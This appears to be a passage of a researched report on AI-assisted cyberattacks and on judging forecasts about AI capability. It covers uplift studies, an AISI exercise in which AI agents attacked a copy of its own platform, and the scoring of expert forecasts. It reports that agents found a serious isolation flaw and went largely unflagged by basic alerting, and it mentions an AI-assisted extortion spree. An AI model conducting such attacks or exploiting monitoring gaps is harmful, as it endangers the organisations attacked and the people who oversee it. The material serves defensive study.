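Even correct attribution does not show that AI changed the outcome. *Canadian government detects suspected AI-assisted cyberattack* (WXXI News, 2026) reports the government as saying that many of the techniques and vulnerabilities were well known, and that AI helped attackers find and use them more quickly. Without AI, some of the same attackers might have got in a week later with ordinary tools, or attacked fewer organisations. A list of incidents does not show which attacks would have happened anyway.

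### Studies of help to human attackers

Researchers can measure how much AI helps people by giving everyone the same task, randomly choosing who may use AI, and comparing the two groups. The difference between their success rates is called the "uplift". If 10% of beginners succeed without AI and 40% succeed with it, the uplift is 30 percentage points. If 90% of experts succeed without it, AI can raise their success rate by at most ten points, although it might also save them a good deal of time.

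Without a random choice, the groups may differ in more than their use of AI. At NeuroGrid, teams that used AI solved more puzzles than teams that did not, but they had chosen to enter as AI teams and may also have differed in skill or enthusiasm.

This evidence is missing for the models that matter most at the moment. AISI did not measure how much the Astra models could help a human attacker. Its autonomous test cannot replace such a study, because a model that fails alone might succeed with a little human guidance, and even one that succeeds might add little to what an expert can already do. AISI has developed a method for measuring how much text-based models could assist in three fraud and cybercrime scenarios. That method would cover more of the path from access to gain.

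Uplift studies have biases of their own. Researchers cannot ask volunteers to commit real crimes, so they use simulated targets. Students who spend an afternoon on a task may gain less from AI than a criminal who has practised with it for months. The students may also be more willing to let an agent act conspicuously, since they don't risk prison if it is detected.

Small test groups also make uplift hard to measure precisely. Suppose six of 20 people succeed without AI and 12 of 20 succeed with it. The measured uplift is 30 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about one point to 59. Attackers may have moved on to a newer model by the time researchers have recruited enough people for a precise answer.

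### Defenders with the same models

Defenders can try models on real systems without breaking the law. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a two-week exercise in which AISI staff used several models to attack a copy of their own research platform. The copy held no real data but had the same monitoring as the original. AISI assumed the attacker already had an ordinary researcher's access and wanted to reach other people's data.

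The staff tried three methods:

| Method | Human work at the start | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A model reviews the source code | Least | Most reports of serious flaws, but many were exaggerated or not exploitable |
| An agent attacks the system by itself | More | Found a serious flaw in how the platform separated users |
| A security researcher directs a model and approves each action | Most | Found the same flaw |

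Exploiting that flaw took five steps, and AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed it. One model found the attack for less than £150, and the whole project used less than £1,000 worth of tokens.

The token bill excludes the largest expense, experienced engineers' time. Code review needed the least preparation but took the most human time, because the engineers had to separate real flaws from false alarms.

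The exercise also provided some of the evidence on detection that Zero Energy lacked. A basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the agent's activity, while a more advanced one flagged some of it, including repeated attempts to obtain credentials. An organisation's chance of catching such an agent may therefore depend heavily on which alerting system it uses.

The exercise is clearly biased as evidence about attackers, because AISI had the source code, inside access and engineers who knew the system, and it did not have to make money from the flaws. AISI is also unusually expert, so a typical company might get less from the same models. But the flaws were real, and AISI had not planted them.

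Other results from defenders are harder to interpret. Two British pilot schemes used AI to help find and fix more than 1,000 vulnerabilities in government systems, according to ITPro. That number is hard to judge without a breakdown by severity and an estimate of how many flaws the staff would have found anyway. Paul Chichester of the NCSC says in Expert Insights' *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams* that the government is finding vulnerabilities that would once have taken weeks or months to find.

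### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

Those who think attackers gain more point out that an attacker needs only one way in, while after finding a flaw, a defender has to test the repair, install it everywhere and keep the service running. The Independent's *AI will ‘pain whole swathe of UK economy before providing net benefit’* reports that Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, worries that AI will reveal more vulnerabilities than organisations can handle. Defenders also have to be more careful with automation. Rik Ferguson of the security company Forescout, quoted in Professional Security's *Cyber Shield comments*, warns that in a hospital or a factory the wrong defensive action can be as disruptive as an attack.

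The case that AI favors defenders starts with what they have access to. They can give a model the source code and a map of the network, which an outside attacker usually lacks. They can also use the strongest closed models openly, months before open-weight models catch up. When a software maker fixes a flaw, everyone who installs the update is protected from it, while each attacker has to find the next flaw separately.

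Much of the disagreement is about when AI will help defenders and which ones it will help. Whitehouse expects a painful period followed by a "far better situation". In *How Frontier AI Is Changing Cybersecurity*, the NI Cyber Security Centre also expects AI to make attacks easier in the near term and sees strong potential for defence later. In an earlier assessment, the NCSC saw only a remote chance that everyone would have access to AI for cyber defence by 2027, and predicted a "digital divide" between systems that keep pace and a large proportion that are more vulnerable.

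A simple example shows how that divide could arise. Suppose attackers need 20 days to exploit a newly published flaw and a company needs 30 days to install the repair, so the company is exposed for ten days. AI then cuts the attackers' time to two days. If the company uses AI to cut its own time to ten days, it is exposed for eight days instead of ten. A company that still takes 30 days is exposed for 28. Haigh's advice to patch within hours would eliminate this exposure, but only for flaws that somebody has published and repaired.

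The longer-term answer depends on whether defenders can find and repair all the flaws. If a program contains a limited number of serious ones, cheap searching should eventually favour defenders, because each repair permanently removes one. If developers add new flaws as fast as they repair old ones, the search never ends, and the advantage goes to whoever acts faster after each discovery. Better searching does little for old systems that nobody can patch any more, which Haigh advises organisations to replace or take offline.

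## How the forecasts turned out and how to check a new one

Peter Haigh expects open-weight models to match OpenAI's Astra models during 2027, a forecast that readers can check at the end of that year. Most predictions about AI and security are harder to check. Some have no deadline, and others depend on a word such as "superhuman" that the forecaster never defined.

### What a forecast needs

A checkable forecast has:

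- a date by which the event should have happened;
- an outcome that somebody can measure;
- a probability;
- a named source that will supply the answer.

Brundage and colleagues wrote in 2018 that AI hacking tools might eventually do better than people, but they gave none of these. Without a date, the prediction can never be shown wrong, because machines that were still behind in 2040 could overtake people later. The reasoning behind the prediction may be good, but we would learn little about the forecasters' judgement if it came true.

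A checkable version might be "There is a 60% chance that an AI agent working without human help will finish ahead of every human team in a Codegate final by 31 December 2027, according to the organisers' published ranking." The forecaster should also say whether the human teams may use AI, as they did in 2026, and what happens to the forecast if the organisers don't invite an agent.

With a probability, anyone can score the forecast. A common measure is the Brier score,

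(p − outcome)²,

where p is the probability and the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The invented Codegate forecast would score (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16 if the agent won and (0.6 − 0)² = 0.36 if it lost. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecast scores 0, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25.

Because the error is squared, forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they actually believe. A forecaster who believes an event has a 70% chance can expect a score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21 by reporting 70%, but 0.30 by reporting 100%, where lower is better.

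Easy questions produce low scores, so forecasters should be compared on the same questions. *AI forecasting in 2026* lists a score of 0.108 for an AI system on two rounds of a test called ForecastBench, and 0.111 for the median superforecaster, a person with an exceptional record in forecasting contests. The difference is tiny, and the AI system made its forecasts after the events, so its search results may have revealed some of the answers.

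### The 2018 outlook and the Black Hat poll

The five-year period that Brundage and colleagues considered ended in early 2023. They gave no probabilities, so their forecasts can't be given a Brier score, and their main prediction applied only if defenders did not keep up. They also thought attackers would probably use machine learning "soon, if they have not done so already", which is hard to refute because "soon" sets no deadline.

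The forecasts were right that AI would let attackers reach more targets with less skill and money. Their timing is less impressive, because the best-documented cases, the extortion spree with Claude Code and the ARTEX campaigns, date from 2025 and 2026. Attackers may have used AI earlier without anyone noticing. Brundage and colleagues pointed out that it can be hard to tell whether a phishing campaign used AI, human labour or simple automation.

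To show that experts expected such attacks soon, they cited a poll taken at the Black Hat security conference in July 2017, in which 62% of respondents believed that attackers would use AI within 12 months. SC Media's *Hackers will weaponize AI, survey says* reports that the poll had only 100 respondents. Even if those 100 were a random sample of attendees, the margin of error would be almost ten percentage points either way.

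The security company Cylance ran the poll and announced the result in *Black Hat Attendees See AI as Double-Edged Sword* (2017). Infosecurity Magazine's *Infosec Pros* notes that Cylance sells AI-based protection. It also describes the 62% as seeing a "high possibility" of such attacks, which is weaker than expecting them.

When 62% of people in a poll expect something, the average probability they assign to it can be higher or lower than 62%. If 62 of 100 people each thought AI attacks were 55% likely and the other 38 thought they were 5% likely, the average would be 36%. If the two groups thought 95% and 45%, it would be 76%.

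In February 2018, about halfway through the 12 months, Brundage and colleagues knew of no publicly documented AI-based attack. The poll had no designated judge of what would count as one, so it has no official result. Attacks in 2025 don't make the forecast correct, because they happened after the period it covered.

### How wording changed the researchers' answers

The long-term claim in the 2018 report relied on a 2016 survey of 352 machine-learning researchers, which Grace, Salvatier and colleagues described in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). Respondents estimated when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and their combined answers gave a 50% chance within 45 years. The 2018 report therefore stated that most researchers thought this more likely than not within fifty years.

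Some respondents were instead asked when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Their combined answers gave a 50% chance of this happening within 122 years. If the 2018 report had cited this question, its readers would have had a very different idea of what researchers expected.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a survey of 2,778 researchers by Grace, Stewart and colleagues, found that the gap remained. In autumn 2023 the 50% date was 2047 for all tasks and 2116 for all occupations. Grace and her colleagues don't know why the dates differ. Only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption, and the question about occupations came after several about particular jobs, such as surgeon. Some respondents may also have considered when employers would adopt the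 machines, despite instructions not to.

The forecasts also depended on the question format. Some people gave the year by which an event would have a 50% chance of happening, and others gave the chance that it would happen within a fixed number of years. For machines that could do every task, the 50% point was 17 years away in the first format and 34 years away in the second. Grace and colleagues did not know which format was more accurate, so they gave the two equal weight. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that turning each person's answers into a curve and combining the curves takes further judgement.

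Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the forecast date for all tasks moved 13 years earlier, from 2060 to 2047, but the dates for 32 particular tasks moved only one year earlier on average, and 11 of them moved later. Researchers apparently did not derive the date for all tasks from their expectations for particular ones, so the 13-year shift is poor evidence about any single ability, such as hacking.

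The 2016 survey covered 32 such tasks, but not hacking, persuasion or target identification. Its forecasts for other tasks give a rough idea of its accuracy. The respondents expected AI to match the best entrants in the Putnam, a university mathematics contest, in about 2050. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Although the contests differ, 2050 now looks far too late.

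The earlier forecasters may have been too optimistic about laundry. They expected a robot to fold it as well and as fast as a typical clothing-shop employee by early 2022. In autumn 2023, researchers still forecast that this would probably be possible within ten years. This is only weak evidence that the first date was too early, because the later survey kept old tasks on its list whether or not machines had already done them.

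*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys like these may include too many researchers who are optimistic about their field. In 2016, 21% of the researchers contacted took part. The research team ran another survey in 2024, and Grace's *FAQ* lists the results as "coming soon".

### Superhuman persuasion without a deadline

In October 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, posted on X that he expected AI to be capable of superhuman persuasion well before it was superhuman at general intelligence. He gave no deadline, only the order in which the two would arrive. That makes the prediction easier to test than a claim that AI will "eventually" be superhuman at persuasion, because it would be wrong if superhuman general intelligence came first. However, Altman didn't define either ability.

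By the definition used here, the first half of Altman's forecast had come true by May 2026 for short text conversations about policy, in which AI changed opinions more than champion debaters did. It had not come true by Linch's broader definition of persuasion. Altman could therefore say that his forecast was right or that it needs more time, depending on the definition. A better forecast would have specified the people AI had to beat, the kind of conversation and the measure of persuasion.

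A forecast can become impossible to check even if it names the source that will settle it. In a survey of forecasts for 2025, the median forecast was a 40% chance that OpenAI would raise its own rating of its models' persuasion risk from medium to high by the end of the year. In April, OpenAI removed persuasion from its rating framework, so there was no longer a rating to check the forecast against. Forecasters can guard against this by naming a second source in advance.

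### One year ahead

That survey came from the AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, and 421 people took part. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, analysed the results with the organisers. The survey included five tests of AI ability:

| Test | Skill | Score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result for 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Hacking puzzles | 35% | 62% | 82% |
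| OSWorld | Using a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Repairing software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| FrontierMath | Hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench | AI research tasks | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |

The forecasts were almost exactly right for FrontierMath and for RE-Bench, which is scaled so that human experts score 1. The forecast for SWE-Bench Verified was seven points too high. The largest miss was on Cybench, where forecasters expected a rise of 27 points and the actual rise was 47.

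Epoch AI suggests two reasons for the miss, based on written explanations from a few dozen respondents. Some respondents thought the test looked hard, and they did not extend the existing trend in scores. Many also expected AI companies to avoid publishing high scores, because evidence that a model was good at hacking would attract scrutiny. Part of the 20-point miss may therefore have come from misjudging what companies would disclose rather than what AI could do.

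These forecasters underestimated AI scores on Cybench, even though half of them expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Those who expected such machines sooner predicted higher scores on the tests but were no more accurate than the others.

The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise three other risk ratings, and all three went up:

- from low to medium for cybersecurity (median forecast 60%);
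- from low to medium for models acting autonomously (65%);
- from medium to high for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks (30%).

The Brier scores are 0.16, 0.12 and 0.49, an average of about 0.26. Answering 50% to all three questions would have scored 0.25. Three questions are too few to judge a forecaster, but they show how one confident mistake can cancel out two forecasts on the right side of 50%.

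Forecasts about the wider world were too low for AI revenue and too high for public concern. The combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI reached $30.4 billion, almost twice the forecast of $16 billion. About 0.6% of Americans named computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, compared with a forecast of 2%. The organisers have since collected predictions for the following year, according to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*.

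### The 2022 tournament

A longer test began in 2022, when 169 superforecasters and specialists in subjects such as AI, climate and nuclear weapons made forecasts for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament and tried to persuade one another to change them. By 2025, 38 of its 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups underestimated AI progress on three language-model tests and the Mathematical Olympiad. Across these four measures, specialists had given the actual results an average probability of 24.6%, and superforecasters 9.7%.

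Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the Olympiad by 2025, which earned a Brier score of about 0.95. The specialists gave it 8.6%, which earned about 0.84. Both scores are close to 1, the worst possible.

The same people were too optimistic about climate technology, so they were not pessimistic about technology in general. In 2024 machines captured about 10,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air, compared with median forecasts of 320,000 from superforecasters and 600,000 from specialists. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity also stayed more expensive than either group expected.

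Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups did no better than two mechanical rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual, but there was no evidence that it beat the trend rule. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that the rules had an advantage because many questions were about unlikely events or things that change slowly. Language models change quickly, so predicting no change in their test scores would have worked poorly.

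### The expert panel in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a monthly survey of AI specialists, superforecasters and members of the public. In late 2025 it asked them to forecast the best AI score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed.

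The apparent jump of five years' expected progress in a few weeks was measured on a set of only 15 problems, as a reader pointed out below the article. GPT-5.2 had solved five. Earlier models had solved three between them, though none had solved more than one. With so few problems, a score of 33% is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 12% to 62%. The experts do seem to have been too cautious, but it is unclear by how much.

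In spring 2026 the panel forecast what METR's 80% time horizon for software tasks would be at the end of the year. The best horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives median forecasts of 3.4 hours from experts and 3.5 from superforecasters. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. The forecasts are for the longest horizon achieved, which cannot fall, so they can only turn out about right or too low.

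The experts' forecast of growth from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in a little over eight months implies doubling about every seven months. That matches METR's old estimate of the trend, as *METR Time Horizons* notes, though the experts may not have used it deliberately. At the more recent pace of doubling about every 4.2 months, the horizon would have reached six hours by the end of the year.

The same survey asked when a model would reach an 80% horizon of eight hours. The median answer was 2030 among experts, 2028 among superforecasters and 2037 among the public. METR may struggle to determine when this happens. The 50% horizon is usually four to six times the 80% horizon, so such a model would have a 50% horizon of 32 to 48 hours, and METR said in May that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

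The panel's next survey, in May and June, was about harm. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median superforecaster gave it 70%, and the public 35%. Checking these forecasts will require deciding which events count as "AI-driven", which may be harder than counting deaths.

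Forecasts of cybercrime losses have a better measure, the total that victims report to the FBI. It was nearly $21 billion in 2025. The median expert forecast was:

| Year | If AI progresses slowly | If AI progresses rapidly |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $25 billion | $31 billion |
| 2028 | $35 billion | $50 billion |
| 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion |

At most one of the two columns can be scored, because one is for slow AI progress and the other is for rapid progress. If progress falls somewhere in between, neither can be scored. The difference between the columns is the experts' estimate of what faster AI progress would add. The FBI's total can't be used to confirm that estimate, because it doesn't separate losses caused by AI from other losses.

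The forecasts also look low beside the recent trend. Reported losses were $10.3 billion in 2022 and about doubled over the next three years. At that rate, they would reach about $87 billion in 2031, above even the experts' median forecast for rapid AI progress. The experts may have good reasons to expect slower growth, but the tournament suggests that forecasters who depart from a trend should explain why.

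The answer to a forecasting question can depend on small details of its wording. Experts gave a 50% chance that the United States, the UK or the EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, just after the survey closed, the American government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. The institute did not count this as such a restriction, because Anthropic had already released the models.

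The wording of an earlier LEAP forecast was also disputed. The institute's announcement, *Introducing LEAP*, stated that experts saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* (2025) objected that the survey had instead asked what percentage of panellists would, at the end of 2030, choose "rapid" as the best description. Everyone could be sure both that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid" and that progress will not be rapid. According to a comment on the announcement, the institute corrected its wording. The critic adds that in one of the institute's earlier surveys, on existential risk, different wording changed people's estimates by a factor of 750,000.

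### Extending a trend

If a quantity doubles every d months, it grows by a factor of 2^(m/d) in m months. Small changes in d make a large difference to the result after a few years, as AISI has found with its cyber time horizons.

In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of hacking task models could complete was doubling every eight months. In February 2026 it revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, based on models since late 2024. Over two years, task length would double three times at the first rate, an 8-fold increase, and about 5.1 times at the second, a 34-fold increase. Claude Sonnet 4.5 could complete 16-minute tasks, so two years of growth from there would lead to tasks of about two hours at the first rate and about nine hours at the second.

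Then Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 substantially exceeded both trends. In May, AISI could not tell whether this was a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend. It had also expected that no 2026 model would solve Zero Energy, its hardest cyber range, but two did.

AISI says its curve is neither a prediction nor a fixed law. The curve rests on only a few models, and leaving out any one of them moves the February estimate of the doubling time to between 4.1 and 5.0 months, which implies 28-fold to 58-fold growth over two years.

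Other groups have made similar estimates. Peters (2025) reports an early one for hacking in *Extending cyber task horizons*. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a later study in which Lyptus Research, an AI safety group, used 291 tasks and tested ten security professionals.

| Estimate | Tasks | Doubling time | Growth over two years |
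|---|---|---|---|
| METR's old trend | Software | 7 months | 11-fold |
| METR's results since late 2024, as calculated by AISI | Software | 4.2 months | 52-fold |
| Peters, June 2025 | Hacking | about 5 months | 28-fold |
| Lyptus, since 2019 | Hacking | 9.8 months | 5-fold |
| Lyptus, since 2024 | Hacking | 5.7 months | 19-fold |
| AISI, November 2025 | Hacking | 8 months | 8-fold |
| AISI, February 2026 | Hacking | 4.7 months | 34-fold |

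Apart from AISI's first estimate, the estimated doubling times for recent models range from 4.2 to 5.7 months. They agree reasonably well, given that the groups used different tasks and success rates. They are also evidence that progress sped up around 2024, since METR's old trend and Lyptus's longer one are both slower. But the slowest of these recent rates implies 19-fold growth over two years, and the fastest implies 52-fold.

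The groups agree much less about how long the horizons are. Peters put the best models' 50% horizon at six minutes in June 2025. Peters's trend, a doubling every five months, would have taken it to about 18 minutes by February 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6. Lyptus measured that model's 50% horizon at about three hours, ten times as long. Progress may have been faster than that trend, but the methods also differed, and Peters gave models only one attempt at each task.

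Raising the token budget from two million to ten million increased the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex from 3.1 to 10.5 hours, according to The Decoder. At the recent rate of progress Lyptus estimates, models would take about ten months to improve that much. Changing the test also affects the result. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) raised the number of tasks that take people eight hours or longer from 14 to 31, and the estimated horizons of all 14 models it re-tested changed somewhat. A forecast of a time horizon should therefore state the token budget, the success rate and the version of the test.

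Trends can also slow down. *METR Time Horizons* puts recent growth at about tenfold a year and predicts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. It argues that developers have been rapidly increasing their spending on reinforcement learning, and cannot keep doing so once it takes up a sizeable share of their computing budget. The hacking results of spring 2026 pointed to faster growth instead, but the prediction also covers 2027.

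### Whether one miss shows a bias

The Cybench result is a single miss, so it is weak evidence that people always underestimate AI, or even just AI hacking. If a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives events a 2.3% chance, about one in 43 of them will still happen. People also tend to pick out the most striking miss after they have seen the results, and any long list of forecasts will contain one.

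A fairer test counts every forecast in a set chosen in advance. In the 2025 survey, results on four of the five tests of ability were above the median forecast and one was below it. If each result had been equally likely to fall on either side, at least four of the five would have fallen on the same side 37.5% of the time, so the survey alone does not show a bias.

Together with the 2022 tournament and the panel's forecasts for LiveCodeBench Pro and METR's time horizon, it makes a better case that forecasters have been too cautious about AI test scores. The number of misses overstates the case, because the same few improvements in language models raised scores on many tests at once. For hacking, the evidence consists of Cybench and AISI's own surprises.

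Readers could reasonably adjust a new forecast of a hacking score slightly upwards, but they have much less reason to do so with a forecast of harm. Forecasters underestimated AI companies' revenue but overestimated public concern, and the first of the panel's forecasts of cybercrime losses, for 2026, can't be checked until the FBI publishes its figures.
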